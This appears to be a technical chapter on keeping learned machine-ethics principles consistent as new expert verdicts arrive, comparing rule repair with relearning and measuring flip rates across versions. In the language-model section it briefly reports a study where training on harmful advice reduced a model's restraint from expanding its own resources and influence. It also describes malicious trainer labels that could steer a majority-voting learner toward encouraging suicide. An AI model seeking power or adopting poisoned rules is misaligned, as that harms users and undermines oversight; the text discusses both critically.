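INTHELEX stores every case it has processed. Di Mauro and colleagues define an incremental learner as one that doesn't reprocess earlier experience, but they consider INTHELEX to fit this definition because it uses the old cases only to guarantee that a repaired rule is still complete and consistent. Other learners can guarantee less because they keep fewer cases.

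| Cases kept | What the repairer can guarantee |
|---|---|
| all | the revised principle fits every earlier verdict |
| a selection | it fits the kept verdicts, and any others that follow from them |
| none | it fits the new verdict |

In the second driving case, a repairer with no memory of past cases could cover the drifting driver by lowering the autonomy bound of its only clause from 2 to −2. The new clause covers this case correctly, but it also covers (0, 0, −2, 0, 0), so taking control for no reason now satisfies the principle. The repairer has no stored case that would reveal this error.

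Testing a principle against only some of the cases is safe if the maintainer chooses them well. The positive case for case 4, (1, 0, −2, 0, 4), is at least as high on every duty as the one for case 6, (0, 0, −2, 0, 2). Any principle made of lower bounds that gets case 6 right therefore gets case 4 right too, and a maintainer could drop case 4 from the test without weakening it. But this depends on the present scores and duties. If the ethicists later rescore case 6, the pedestrian case, or withdraw their verdict on it, case 4 matters again. It is better to leave case 4 out of the routine test than to delete it from the record.

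A program can also select the cases it can't yet fit. Di Mauro and colleagues describe such a strategy for the clustering program COBWEB, in which the program puts difficult examples into a buffer and reconsiders them when the buffer is full. In some experiments, the program had to buffer as much as 90% of the data to get good clusters.

Ethical records are rarely too long to store, but checking them can be slow if the rules are complicated. An index helps. Katzouris and colleagues describe a version of INTHELEX, built for larger data sets, that links each clause to the examples it covers. When the program tightens a clause, it rechecks only those examples.

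### Why "unless" conditions make old cases necessary

Many rule learners set an example aside once a clause covers it, then work on the remaining examples. This doesn't harm completeness when the rules have no negation, because adding a clause can't remove another clause's coverage. When the rules have "unless" conditions, an example that was set aside may no longer be covered after a new clause is added.

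Suppose a car's rule is to leave the driver in control unless there is an emergency, and the program has to learn what an emergency is. The rule correctly leaves control with a driver who is speeding to get a passenger to hospital, so the program discards that case. Later it learns of a driver who is far over the speed limit for no apparent reason, and adds a clause that counts speeding as an emergency. The new clause gives the right answer for this case, but it also makes the car take control from the driver going to the hospital. The program can't detect this mistake because it has discarded the only case that would reveal it.

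Conditions of this kind also break the usual pattern, in which loosening a rule adds coverage and tightening it removes coverage. Katzouris and colleagues give an example from video surveillance, where one rule defines when a fight starts and another when it ends. Two people are fighting, and one of them takes a step while they are still close together. If a fight ends whenever somebody walks, the program wrongly marks this one as over. Tightening the rule so that a fight ends only when somebody walks *away* makes the program correctly mark it as continuing, so the set of rules with the stricter clause covers more of the fight.

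If a principle contains "unless" conditions, its maintainer has to recheck both the positive and negative cases after every change. This matters in ethics because many moral rules, like Ross's prima facie duties, allow exceptions.

### ILED

Katzouris and colleagues designed ILED for rules with negation and for records too large to load at once. The program keeps the whole record in an external database, reads it in batches called windows, and revises its rules when they fail on a new window.

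Going back to the database is slow, so ILED gives each clause a support set that summarizes past cases. The set contains the most detailed versions of the clause that still cover the same examples. In the first window of one surveillance example, a fight starts when one person is active, the other moves abruptly and the two are close together. ILED learns a very general clause, that a fight starts when somebody is active, and stores the full description in the support set. In the second window, a fight starts when one person is active, the other kicks and they are close together. The clause already covers this fight, but ILED adds the second description to the support set. In the third window, one person is active while the other walks at a distance, and there is no fight, so the clause is too general. Both stored descriptions include closeness and the third scene lacks it, so ILED adds closeness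 as a condition. It doesn't need to consult the database, because the support set shows that the narrower clause still covers both earlier fights.

If no single condition works, ILED can replace a clause with several narrower ones. For the care robot, this would avoid the exception. The support set of the merged clause would contain the descriptions (2, 0, −1) and (0, 2, −1), and the program could split the clause into one that requires considerable harm prevention and one that requires considerable benefit, neither of which covers (1, 1, −1).

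ILED has to go back to the old cases only when it adds a new clause. Katzouris and colleagues prove that one pass through them is then enough to make the revised rules fit the whole record. The program checks the new clause against each old window and narrows the clause wherever it covers a negative example. Narrowing can't create a new error in a window the program has already checked, and the support set ensures that the clause still covers the examples it was added for.

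The proof depends on ILED never deleting a clause or removing a condition, though it may add clauses and narrow existing ones. Allowing deletions would force the program to backtrack through the old cases, and the computation required would grow exponentially. Katzouris and colleagues explicitly assume that the labels contain no contradictions and that what ILED has learned will remain valid. If no permitted revision fits the record, the program stops without a solution. ILED can therefore maintain a principle as experts add verdicts, but not if they reverse earlier ones.

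### ILED compared with a batch learner

ILED is based on XHAIL, a batch learner that processes all its examples together and has to start again when new ones arrive. Katzouris and colleagues compared the two on recognizing when people in videos were moving together, meeting or fighting. They wrote their own version of XHAIL because the original was not available at the time.

For the first test, they selected 1,000 examples from real videos and used 90% for learning and the rest for testing in each run. For the second, they generated about 100,000 artificial examples that were more complicated, learned from 1,000 at a time and tested on the rest. Precision is the share of reported events that were real, and recall is the share of real events that the program reported.

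| | ILED, windows of 10 | ILED, windows of 50 | ILED, windows of 100 | XHAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real videos** | | | | |
| learning time (seconds) | 34 | 23 | 287 | 1,561 |
| size of the learned rules | 17.8 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 15.0 |
| precision (%) | 98.7 | 99.8 | 99.97 | 99.97 |
| recall (%) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.99 | 99.99 |
| **Artificial data** | | | | |
| learning time (seconds) | 39 | 34 | 468 | 21,429 |
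| size of the learned rules | 143.5 | 138.5 | 126.4 | 118.2 |
| precision (%) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 63.2 | 63.8 |
| recall (%) | 68.2 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 71.9 |

On the artificial data, ILED took about half a minute with windows of 50 examples, while XHAIL took almost six hours. On the real videos, ILED was almost as accurate as XHAIL. On the harder data, with windows of ten, ILED's rules were 21% larger than XHAIL's and its precision was eight percentage points lower. The gap nearly closed with windows of 100.

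The results are less favourable to repair in ethics than they look. Ethicists usually judge one case at a time, which is the smallest possible window, and ILED did worst with small windows. Its main advantage, speed, matters little for a record of a few dozen cases. Katzouris and colleagues also removed wrongly labelled examples from the real videos before the test, so ILED's high scores on those videos don't show how well it handles mistaken verdicts.

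A third test, on bus and tram data, was much harder. The programs had to learn nine interrelated definitions, such as what counts as low driving quality, from samples of only 20 examples. XHAIL took more than four hours, and ILED took between one and two. Precision and recall were around 60–66% for both. Some of the definitions were needlessly long and hard for an expert to understand. The results improved when the researchers used their knowledge of the domain to learn the simple definitions first and build the complicated ones from them. ILED could then process all 50,000 examples, and with the larger windows its definitions came close to the rules experts wrote by hand. Ethicists could divide a principle in the same way, for instance by settling what counts as a fully autonomous refusal before asking when to accept one.

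### Learning rules for customer service

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi applied ILED to machine ethics. They wanted rules for judging what customer service staff, and eventually chatbots, say to customers. Company codes of ethics require honesty and confidentiality but seldom specify what that means in a particular conversation.

Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi began with the program XHAIL in *Learning Answer Set Programming Rules For Ethical Machines* (2019). They gave it five answers, three of them labelled unethical. In 1.7 seconds it learned that an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is irrelevant, such as calling a product environmentally friendly when the customer's question has nothing to do with that. A second run produced three rules from three kinds of case in 9.4 seconds. XHAIL would have had to relearn from the whole record whenever a case arrived, so they planned to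 move to an incremental learner.

*Towards Ethical Machines Via Logic Programming* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2019) describes the use of ILED. A trainer enters requests and responses and labels each response. In the first case, an employee calls a product a healthy way to lose weight without evidence, and the trainer labels this unethical. ILED's first rule is that every answer is unethical, which is complete and consistent while there is only one case. In the second case, the answer is supported by evidence and the trainer labels it acceptable, so ILED narrows the rule to answers without supporting evidence.

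The published example has only six cases, each in its own window, and the paper says only that the preliminary experiment used "a small set of examples". It reports no accuracy, no learning times and no test on new conversations. The example also fails the record test. In the fourth case, the description doesn't mention evidence, and the trainer labels the answer acceptable. If no mention of evidence means that there was none, the learned rules classify this answer as unethical. If it doesn't, the rule learned from the second case fails to cover the third, an unethical answer whose description doesn't mention evidence either. Yet the published table leaves that rule unchanged at the third step. The paper shows how somebody could use ILED to learn ethical rules, but it gives no evidence that the rules would be good.

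Later publications added little evidence. Dyoub and Costantini (2020) call their tests preliminary in *Towards an ILP Application in Machine Ethics*. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020) contains no new evaluation and names another learner, ILASP, as a next step. The researchers have since extended the idea to care robots that learn from a human teacher.

According to its documentation, *ILED*, the ILED program treats any instance of the judged relation that the user doesn't list as positive as negative. This is reasonable in event recognition, because an annotator who watches the whole video marks every fight. But if ILED is applied to ethical cases, an answer that the trainer never evaluated counts as "not unethical", and the coverage constraint then preserves that label as if it were a real judgment.

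### Dropping verdicts to keep the repair going

ILED cannot handle conflicting verdicts. *Ethical Decision-Making Framework Based on Incremental ILP Considering Conflicts* (Wang, Li and Bao, 2024) attributes this to ILED's lack of an operation for removing rules and presents a successor, ICILP/R*, to address it. When verdicts conflict, ICILP/R* gives up the coverage constraint. It scores each rule by the number of positive examples it covers minus the number of examples that conflict with it, keeps the highest-scoring rule and drops the rest.

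In Wang and colleagues' ethical test, a chatbot receives a message from a teenager who wants to die. Some of the people training it suggest restraining the teenager, and others encourage suicide. The program keeps the rule that recommends restraint, which Wang and colleagues count as a success because it agrees with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But the program scores rules only by counting examples, so if more of the trainers had been malicious, it would have kept the rule that encourages suicide.

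They also corrupted some of the labels in 1,000 video examples and compared ICILP/R* with two simple modifications of ILED, one of which discards any window that causes a conflict. ICILP/R* did best, but its F1 score on new examples, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.93 with 0.1% of the labels corrupted to 0.73 with 0.2% and 0.66 with 1%.

Overriding mistaken labels by majority makes sense for video, where the errors are accidental and there are thousands of examples. An ethical record may contain one careful verdict on an unusual case and several hasty ones on a common case, and counting verdicts does nothing to protect the careful one. A maintainer who uses such a program should at least make it report every verdict it drops, so that the ethicists can decide whether the verdict was wrong.

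### Signs that repair is going wrong

Repair can satisfy the coverage constraint at every step and still leave a bad principle. The care robot's principle gained an exception that hid a faulty clause. The number of clauses can also grow, since ILED adds one whenever it can't make the existing clauses cover a new case. Katzouris and colleagues point out that ILED chooses the new clause at random from those that suit the current window equally well. A poor choice may need many refinements later, and the rules end up longer than necessary.

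A condition added early can also remain after it is no longer needed. GenEth's two-case driving principle wrongly covers the negative case of case 4, (−1, 0, 2, 0, −4), which is worse on both collisions and harm. To exclude it, a program that repairs as ILED does could add either harm ≥ −3 or collision ≥ 0. Suppose it adds the collision condition. When case 6 arrives, the clause also covers (0, 0, 2, 0, −2), so the program has to add a condition on harm, such as harm ≥ −1, which would have been enough for both cases. But the program can't remove conditions, so the one on collisions stays. From then on, the clause never allows the car to respect the driver's wishes if doing so even slightly increases the risk to a vehicle, although no ethicist has considered that trade-off.

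A maintainer can watch for these problems with a few simple counts:

- **Exceptions per hundred cases.** Each exception is a verdict that the principle remembers without having learned anything from it.
- **Clauses per hundred cases, and the share of clauses that cover only one case.** If both stay high as the record grows, the principle is turning into a list of cases.
- **Conditions and clauses that can be deleted without changing any result on the record.** These may be leftovers from early choices. They may also be useful, like GenEth's collision clause, so the ethicists should look at them before anyone deletes them.
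- **Revisions per clause.** The version of INTHELEX for larger data sets keeps a history of each clause's refinements and counts how many each example has caused. A clause that needs constant correction was probably a poor choice to begin with.

These figures mean little when there are few cases. One exception among the care robot's three verdicts is a rate of 33 per hundred, and half of the clauses that INTHELEX's procedure produced for the driving record cover only one case. The trend is more informative, because a principle that needs repairs as often at its two-hundredth case as at its twentieth is not stabilizing. By contrast, when ILED learned the bus and tram definitions one level at a time, it reached the complete definition of each event within about three minutes and spent the rest of the time confirming it on new data.

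The maintainer also needs to find out whether an exception came from the verdicts or from the repairs. Two verdicts conflict only if their positive cases sum to zero or less on every duty, so the maintainer can check by adding the exceptional verdict's positive case to each of the others. For the care robot, the third verdict gives (1, −1, 0) with the first and (−1, 1, 0) with the second. Each sum is positive on one duty, so the third verdict conflicts with neither. Its exception came from the merged clause, which adding more exceptions would never have repaired.

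## Relearning the principle from scratch

GenEth discards its current principle after every case and searches again using the whole case record, even though it receives cases one at a time. Di Mauro and colleagues call this approach "revolutionary", as opposed to the "evolutionary" approach of repairing the existing principle.

In the steps that Anderson and Anderson list for the driving cases, GenEth responds to a new case by adding any new duties, widening the range of scores if necessary and updating the earlier cases to match. It then goes back to a single clause that covers everything and raises the bounds as it did for the first case. Any further clause also starts at the lowest bounds and must cover at least one positive case that the earlier clauses miss.

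GenEth keeps only the case record from one search to the next. Case 3, the drive to the hospital, required no change to the principle, but GenEth still restarted from a clause that covers everything, now with five duties instead of three. It arrived at the same two clauses as before.

### What a fresh search removes

The care robot's three verdicts show the main benefit. Repair merged the first two verdicts into one loose clause and then had to list part of the third as an exception. A fresh search can end with these three clauses instead:

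- preventing harm ≥ 2
- doing good ≥ 2
- preventing harm ≥ −1 and doing good ≥ −1 and autonomy ≥ 0

They fit all three verdicts without an exception and no longer permit (0, 0, −1), the intervention that restricts the patient for no benefit.

Relearning also eliminates leftover conditions. A program that repaired the two-case driving principle instead could have added a condition on collisions that it could never remove. GenEth's six-case principle has no such condition in its clause about autonomy, because a search that includes the pedestrian case from the start doesn't need one.

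Starting again also makes corrections easy. GenEth's users can edit or delete cases, and its list of duties and their ranges grows or shrinks to match the current cases. If the ethicists delete a case, it has no effect on the next principle.

Relearning is slower than repair, but its more serious cost is that answers can change between versions.

### How an unjudged answer changes

Suppose taking control would slightly reduce the risk of a minor collision, with nobody in danger, but would override the driver. The differentials are (1, 0, −2, 0, 0). Under the three-case principle, the car leaves the driver in control, because neither clause covers taking control and the longer clause covers the swapped comparison, (−1, 0, 2, 0, 0). The four-case principle returns a tie, because its collision clause covers taking control and its autonomy clause still covers leaving the driver in control. The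 six-case principle also returns a tie.

The ethicists withdrew no verdict between these versions, and they never judged this comparison. They did judge case 4, in which taking control both prevents severe harm and reduces the damage from a collision. GenEth added the clause collision ≥ 1 to cover that case. The clause harm ≥ 1 would have fitted the judged cases equally well, and with it the driver would have kept control in the minor collision too.

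The coverage constraint permits this because it protects only judged cases. A nurse or driver used to the machine's behaviour doesn't know which situations the ethicists judged, and most situations they encounter will be unjudged.

### Measuring a flip rate

A maintainer can measure how much a new version changes by running both versions on a fixed set of unjudged cases. For each comparison, a principle gives one of four answers: the first action, the second action, a tie or no preference. The flip rate is the share of comparisons on which the two versions give different answers. For an old principle P, a new principle P′ and a set U of unjudged comparisons,

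flip rate = (number of comparisons in U where P and P′ give different answers) / (number of comparisons in U).

The maintainer should choose U, the set of unjudged comparisons, before relearning, because someone who has already seen the new principle may pick comparisons that make it look good. The maintainer then has to run each version of the principle on every comparison in both directions, since a single direction can't distinguish a preference from a tie. If the ethicists add a duty, somebody also has to score it for every comparison in U. Once the ethicists judge a comparison, the maintainer should remove it from U.

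The driving example has 18,225 possible comparisons, few enough to use them all. Excluding the six judged cases and their mirror images leaves 18,213. The table compares GenEth's successive principles with those that INTHELEX's repair procedure produced from the same cases.

| Case added | Changed by relearning | Of these, reversed | Changed by repair | Of these, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7,288 (40%) | 1,456 | 998 (5%) | 0 |
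| 3 | 0 | 0 | 298 (2%) | 0 |
| 4 | 5,182 (28%) | 70 | 318 (2%) | 0 |
| 5 and 6 | 4,948 (27%) | 44 | 1,036 (6%) | 0 |

Repair looks far more stable, and on this record it never withdrew an answer. It only loosened clauses or added new ones, so each change added answers where the previous version had none. But this principle seldom gives an answer, so there were few to withdraw. Repair would also have withdrawn answers if it had needed to tighten a clause.

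Outright reversals were rare in GenEth's later versions. After case 4, most of the changes (4,464 of 5,182) turned a clear preference into a tie. Whether that matters depends on how the machine breaks ties. If the car leaves the driver in control when there is a tie, the minor-collision example ends the same way under both principles. The flip rate is therefore worth measuring a second time, on the actions the machine would take after breaking ties.

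These percentages give a rare combination of scores the same weight as a common one. It is better to draw U from the machine's logs, or to ask the people who work with it to describe typical situations. With 200 situations and a true flip rate of 28%, the estimate will usually be within about six percentage points of the true rate. If none of the 200 situations flip, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

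Among the principles that fit the record, the one with the lowest flip rate may not be the best choice. In the driving cases, if GenEth had covered case 4 with harm ≥ 1 instead of collision ≥ 1, the flip rate would have been 31% instead of 28%. But that principle would have returned a tie on the pedestrian case, whereas GenEth's actual four-case principle left the driver in control. The three-case principle was already wrong about the pedestrian, and staying close to it preserved the mistake.

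A principle can fit the record at every stage and still never settle. *The Prioritized Inductive Logic Programs* (Ma, Sui and Xu) gives the example of learning the even numbers from 0, 2, 4 and so on. One learner concludes that 0 is even and that x + 2 is even if x is, and never has to revise this. Another, having seen the numbers up to 2n, concludes that 2n is even and that x is even if x + 2 is. This fits every example so far but covers nothing beyond them, so the learner has to revise it forever. A maintainer can check for this problem by plotting the flip rate over successive versions. If the rate stays high as the record grows and nobody is adding duties, the learner is probably not converging.

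### Negative flips in other classifiers

Developers of image and text classifiers have the same problem. An updated model can be more accurate on average and still get some items wrong that the old model got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these errors negative flips and defines the negative flip rate as their share of all test items. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, instead divide by the number of items the old model got right. If the old model was right on 800 of 1,000 items and the new one gets 40 of those wrong, the first definition gives 4% and the second 5%, so anyone comparing published rates has to check which definition the researchers used.

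*Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) credits Bansal and colleagues with the term "backward compatibility" for updates that avoid such losses. It describes two measures: the fraction of correct predictions that stay correct, and the probability that an error the new model makes is one the old model also made.

The coverage constraint requires a negative flip rate of zero on the case record. According to *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026), Xie and colleagues tried the same with classifiers. They formulated a model update as an optimization problem in which the negative flip rate must be zero or below a set limit, then relaxed the limit into a training objective. No such limit is possible for unjudged ethical cases, because nobody has said which answer is right. The flip rate counts every change, and experts must judge the changed cases to determine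 which flips were improvements.

Research on classifiers also shows that flips can occur without a change of opinion. In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023) found that just retraining a model on updated data introduces negative flips. They reduced these by blending the old model's weights with the new one's. *MUSCLE* (2024) instead trains an extra component to keep a new language model compatible with its predecessor. On classification tasks, this cut the negative flip rate by 40% for the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2, but by only 1–5% where the new model was much better than the old one.

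Clauses can't be blended the way Schumann and colleagues blended weights, but the old version can be kept as a fallback. Sheng and Lu tried this with language models, sending the 10% of questions that looked riskiest back to the old model. This raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one test of programming problems, but the gain was unclear in other tests because going back to the old model also loses answers that the new one gets right. They had difficulty predicting which questions would flip, but with a principle made of clauses, a program can list every comparison on which the two versions disagree.

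### Changed answers after language-model updates

Language models give moral advice to many people, and their developers update them often. The best item-by-item counts of what updates break come from questions with known answers. Sheng and Lu studied five updates within families of small open models released between 2023 and 2025. Each update raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. Yet on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the older models had each solved 43 to 125 problems, and their successors failed on 10 to 17 of those.

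Average scores can hide most of the individual answers that change between model generations. *The Moving Target* (2026) tested successive generations of four open model lines on 200 fixed questions about trustworthiness, and scores changed by an average of between 6.4 and 9.4 percentage points from one generation to the next. A net gain of six points could mean that a model gained six points and lost none, or that it gained sixteen and lost ten.

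Measuring how an update changes a model's moral judgments requires separating the update's effect from the model's ordinary inconsistency. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Claude models gave the same answer 97.5–98.8% of the time when asked identical moral questions again after two to four weeks, while a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time after a few days. A flip rate of 10% after an update would therefore be unusually high for the Claude models but not for the GPT model. The paper also reports that a model's behaviour had drifted although its recorded identifier had not changed.

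A model's reasoning setting can also change its verdicts. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) compared each model's answers with and without extended reasoning, taking the majority of three answers in each mode. Switching modes changed the verdict in 1% of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6% for GPT-5.5 and 9% for Qwen3.5, even though none of the models had been updated in between. Anyone comparing two releases in different modes would therefore wrongly attribute such differences to the update.

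Prompt wording is another confounder. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) used many versions of the prompt to repeat an earlier comparison of OpenAI models on the trolley problem. The earlier finding that reasoning models were more utilitarian did not hold up on that dilemma, and he concludes that tests with a single prompt are unreliable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) alters details that shouldn't matter, such as the weather or the time of day. Counting how many answers change is one way to check whether wording is affecting the results.

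The evidence on whether updating language models improves their moral answers is mixed. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) tested 52 models, including several versions of some, on dilemmas for self-driving cars and found that updates did not consistently bring their answers closer to people's preferences. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) cites a study that traced changes in moral values across versions of 14 models, but notes that neither it nor similar studies report the smallest change they could have detected.

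Kaplan's remedy is a null test, which compares a model with itself to show how much apparent change is noise. Applying a written principle requires no such test, because the same clauses and scores always give the same answer. But learning the principle may require one. If the learner chooses at random between principles that fit equally well, the maintainer should run it twice on an unchanged record and use the flip rate between the two results as the baseline.

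Kaplan also gives a reason to break the flip rate down by duty. In a preliminary run, he trained a model on harmful advice and then tested it on seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score changed by less than three points, which was within the noise, but the model's score for declining to expand its own resources and influence fell by about 18 points. Similarly, a modest overall flip rate for a care robot could hide a large change in how it treats refusals.

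### ID5R: step-by-step revision with the batch result

Repairing a principle can give the same result as relearning it from scratch. *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (Utgoff, 1989) introduces ID5R, an algorithm that revises a decision tree one case at a time and always ends with the tree that a batch program would have built from all the cases together.

A decision tree classifies a case by testing its attributes one at a time. The batch program, Quinlan's ID3, first picks the attribute that leaves the least uncertainty about the class, splits the cases by their values for that attribute, and repeats this for each group. A new case can change which attribute is best, and if that happens near the top of the tree, everything below it may have to change.

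An earlier incremental program, ID4, dealt with this by discarding everything below the changed question. For some concepts the best first question kept changing, so ID4 repeatedly discarded its work and never learned them. ID5R rearranges the tree instead. To move a question to the top of the tree, it first moves that question to the top of each branch and then swaps the tree's first two levels. It then checks whether each branch still starts with the best question, and rearranges those that don't.

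Utgoff's example describes eight people by height, hair colour and eye colour. After three of them, the tree splits first on eye colour, but after five it splits first on hair colour. The final tree puts dark-haired people in one class and red-haired people in the other, and separates blond people by eye colour. ID3 builds an equivalent tree from all eight at once.

ID5R can do this because it stores much more than the tree. At each question, it keeps counts of the positive and negative cases for each value of every attribute still available at that point, including attributes the tree doesn't currently use. In the driving example, with its five duties and their ranges, the first question alone has 74 counts. The end of each branch stores its cases, leaving out the values that earlier questions have already fixed. When ID5R rearranges the tree, it adds up old counts to get the new ones instead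 of going back through the record. For ID5R to match ID3, both programs must also break ties between equally good attributes in the same way.

ID5R uses what it stores to reconsider earlier choices and replace poor ones, whereas INTHELEX only checks repairs against its old cases.

This saves time only on large records. Rebuilding a tree with ID3 after every case takes, in the worst case, a number of additions equal to

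d(d + 1)/2 × n(n + 1)/2,

for d attributes and n cases. Five duties and 200 cases need about 300,000 additions, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The worst-case cost of ID5R grows in proportion to n rather than n², but it also grows exponentially with the number of attributes. With five attributes of five values each, and ignoring constant factors, its bound becomes the lower one only after about 625 cases. Typical performance is better than these bounds suggest. The Machine Learning Laboratory's *How to Run ITI/DMTI*, the manual for another program of this kind, describes incremental learning as usually much cheaper than rebuilding.

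ID5R ends with the same tree that batch training would build, so its answers to unjudged cases change exactly as they would if the maintainer rebuilt the tree every time. It also treats the values of an attribute as separate categories, so it ignores their order, such as a differential of 2 being more than a differential of 1. GenEth's lower bounds depend on that order.

### Choosing between repair and relearning

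Four questions about the record and its users settle most of the choice.

| Consideration | Repair is the better choice if | Relearning is the better choice if |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the record | a fresh search takes hours | a fresh search takes seconds or minutes |
| Need for stable answers | people rely on the current answers and nobody has time to review changes | the principle is not yet in use, or experts can review changes first |
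| Exceptions | there are few, or they come from verdicts that conflict | they accumulate although no verdicts conflict |
| New duties | the duties and old scores are unchanged | the ethicists have added a duty or rescored old cases |

Adding new duties should usually be reason enough to relearn the principle from scratch. Once the ethicists have rescored the old cases, clauses that earlier repairs fitted to the old scores may no longer cover the cases they came from. Relearning removes exceptions that came from those repairs, but not exceptions that came from conflicting verdicts.

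When the record is small but people depend on stable answers, a mixed policy is better than either method alone:

1. Repair the principle after each new case, so that the machine always has one that fits the record.
2. Relearn at regular intervals, perhaps every 20 cases, and also whenever a repair produces an exception or the ethicists add a duty. Don't install the result yet.
3. Run the record test on the relearned principle, then list the unjudged comparisons on which it differs from the one in use.
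4. Group the differences by the clause or bound that caused them, and send the experts a few examples from each group without revealing which version gave which answer.
5. Add the experts' verdicts to the record, relearn once more, and repeat steps 3 and 4 if this produces new kinds of difference. Install the relearned principle once the experts accept the changes. Until then, keep the repaired one.

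Grouping makes the review manageable because all 5,182 answers that changed after case 4 trace back to two edits, the new collision clause and the new bound on harm. The ethicists could start with the example that asks whether the car should override the driver to slightly reduce the risk of a minor collision. If they said no, their verdict would be compatible with the other four, but the next search could no longer use collision ≥ 1 as a clause on its own.

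Every later version of the principle has to preserve each such answer, so the experts should consider these examples as carefully as any other case and be free to leave one undecided.

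## How the order of cases changes the principle

A program that repairs its principle after each case has to generalize before the later cases arrive. If the same cases arrived in a different order, it might generalize differently. The coverage constraint doesn't prevent this, because it only requires the two resulting principles to agree on the judged cases.

Di Mauro, Esposito and colleagues (2004, *A Backtracking strategy for Order-Independent Incremental Learning*) say that a learner shows an order effect on a set of examples if at least two orders of that set lead to different results. A learner is order-sensitive if it shows an order effect on at least one set. An order-sensitive learner may therefore still give the same result for every order of a particular case record, so a maintainer has to test that record. Some differences are harmless, because two principles can have different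 clauses but give the same answers.

The order of cases can change the principle because the learner commits to repairs early. When a new case doesn't fit the current principle, several repairs would usually work. The learner picks one using only the cases it has seen so far, and later cases may not suit that choice. It then builds on the revised principle, so each choice restricts later repairs.

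### Three verdicts and three principles

A constructed example shows how much can depend on this. No ethicist gave these verdicts. The duties are, in order, honesty, privacy and harm prevention, and the positive cases are:

- **A: (1, 1, −1).** Slight gains in honesty and privacy justify preventing slightly less harm.
- **B: (0, −1, 2).** Preventing considerable harm justifies a slight loss of privacy.
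- **C: (−1, 0, 2).** Preventing considerable harm justifies a slight loss of honesty.

The repair rule is a simplified version of INTHELEX's. The program lowers a clause's bounds just enough to cover a new case. If the lowered clause would also cover a negative case, the program instead adds a new clause with the new case's own values as its bounds.

Any two of these cases can share a clause, but all three can't. A clause covering all three would need bounds no higher than (−1, −1, −1), so it would also cover (−1, −1, 1), the negative case of A. So the first two cases to arrive always merge, and the last always gets its own clause.

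| Last case | Clause from the other two | Clause from the last case | Answer on (1, −1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | (0, −1, −1) | (−1, 0, 2) | favours honesty |
| B | (−1, 0, −1) | (0, −1, 2) | favours privacy |
| A | (−1, −1, 2) | (1, 1, −1) | no preference |

All three principles fit the record without exceptions, so the record test doesn't distinguish them. But they give different verdicts on (1, −1, 0), which nobody has judged. For example, a relative might ask a care robot whether the patient had visitors, when no harm depends on the answer. The robot can tell the truth, which is more honest, or say that it doesn't know, which protects the patient's privacy. If C came last, the truthful answer meets every bound of the clause (0, −1, −1), and the robot tells the truth. If B came last, the evasive answer, (−1, 1, 0), meets every bound of (−1, 0, −1), and the robot evades the question.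 Two hospitals with the same verdicts and the same software could therefore end up with robots that do opposite things because the hospitals took the cases in different orders.

The principles disagree on more than this one question. The scores in the example allow 45 comparisons, of which 39 are unjudged. All three principles agree on 16 of those, and at least two differ on each of the other 23. On six comparisons, the C-last and B-last principles give opposite rankings.

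The merged clauses cause the problem because they keep the concessions made in the verdicts but omit the reasons for them. Verdict A allowed slightly more harm because both honesty and privacy improved. Verdict B allowed a loss of privacy because this prevented considerable harm. The clause that merges them, (0, −1, −1), allows both losses together without requiring any gain.

The precaution suggested for the care robot, storing one negative case per duty at the start, helps here too. It prevents A from merging with B or C but still lets B and C merge, so all six orders lead to the A-last principle, which gives no preference on (1, −1, 0). But even with this precaution, the verdicts (2, 2, −1), (2, −1, 2) and (−1, 2, 2) still produce three different principles, because each pair of cases shares a duty on which both have positive values.

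### Why relearning still meets a tie

Relearning from all three cases at once removes the effect of their arrival order but doesn't settle which principle to choose. Fitting the record takes two clauses, and the cases can be paired in three ways, each giving a two-clause principle, so a preference for fewer clauses doesn't distinguish between them. A preference for general principles rules out the A-last principle, which covers 12 of the 45 comparisons, but the other two tie at 26 each.

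No selection rule can break this tie using the record alone. Swapping the labels "honesty" and "privacy" throughout leaves A the same and turns B into C and C into B, so the record as a whole is unchanged. The record therefore supports favouring honesty exactly as much as favouring privacy. A learner that favours one must be relying on something else, such as the order of the cases, the order of the duties or a random number.

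The order of cases may affect GenEth's principle, even though GenEth relearns from scratch. Anderson and Anderson say that it raises the lower bounds "systematically", but they don't specify which bound it raises first when several would work. For case 4 of the driving record, it used a collision clause where a harm clause would have fitted equally well, and collision had entered its list of duties earlier. If GenEth breaks ties by position in that list, the order of the cases can influence its principle, because it adds duties as cases introduce them. Di Mauro and colleagues note that the order of a learner's attributes can cause order effects, as can the order of its examples.

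It is safer for the program to report the tie and let the experts decide. If the program chose for them, it would only be guessing, and an unreported guess looks just like a preference that the experts expressed. Until they decide, the machine should treat the comparison as undecided and follow whatever default they have approved for ties.

Suppose the experts answer that honesty wins, so (1, −1, 0) becomes a positive case. The C-last principle already gives this verdict. The A-last principle needs one lower bound on privacy. The B-last principle is wrong, because its clause (−1, 0, −1) covers the new negative case, (−1, 1, 0). Raising the clause's bound on honesty would exclude C, raising the bound on harm prevention would exclude A, and raising the bound on privacy far enough would exclude both. The program has to list an exception, although the four verdicts don't conflict. To avoid the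 exception, it would have to undo the merge of A and C.

### Undoing earlier repairs

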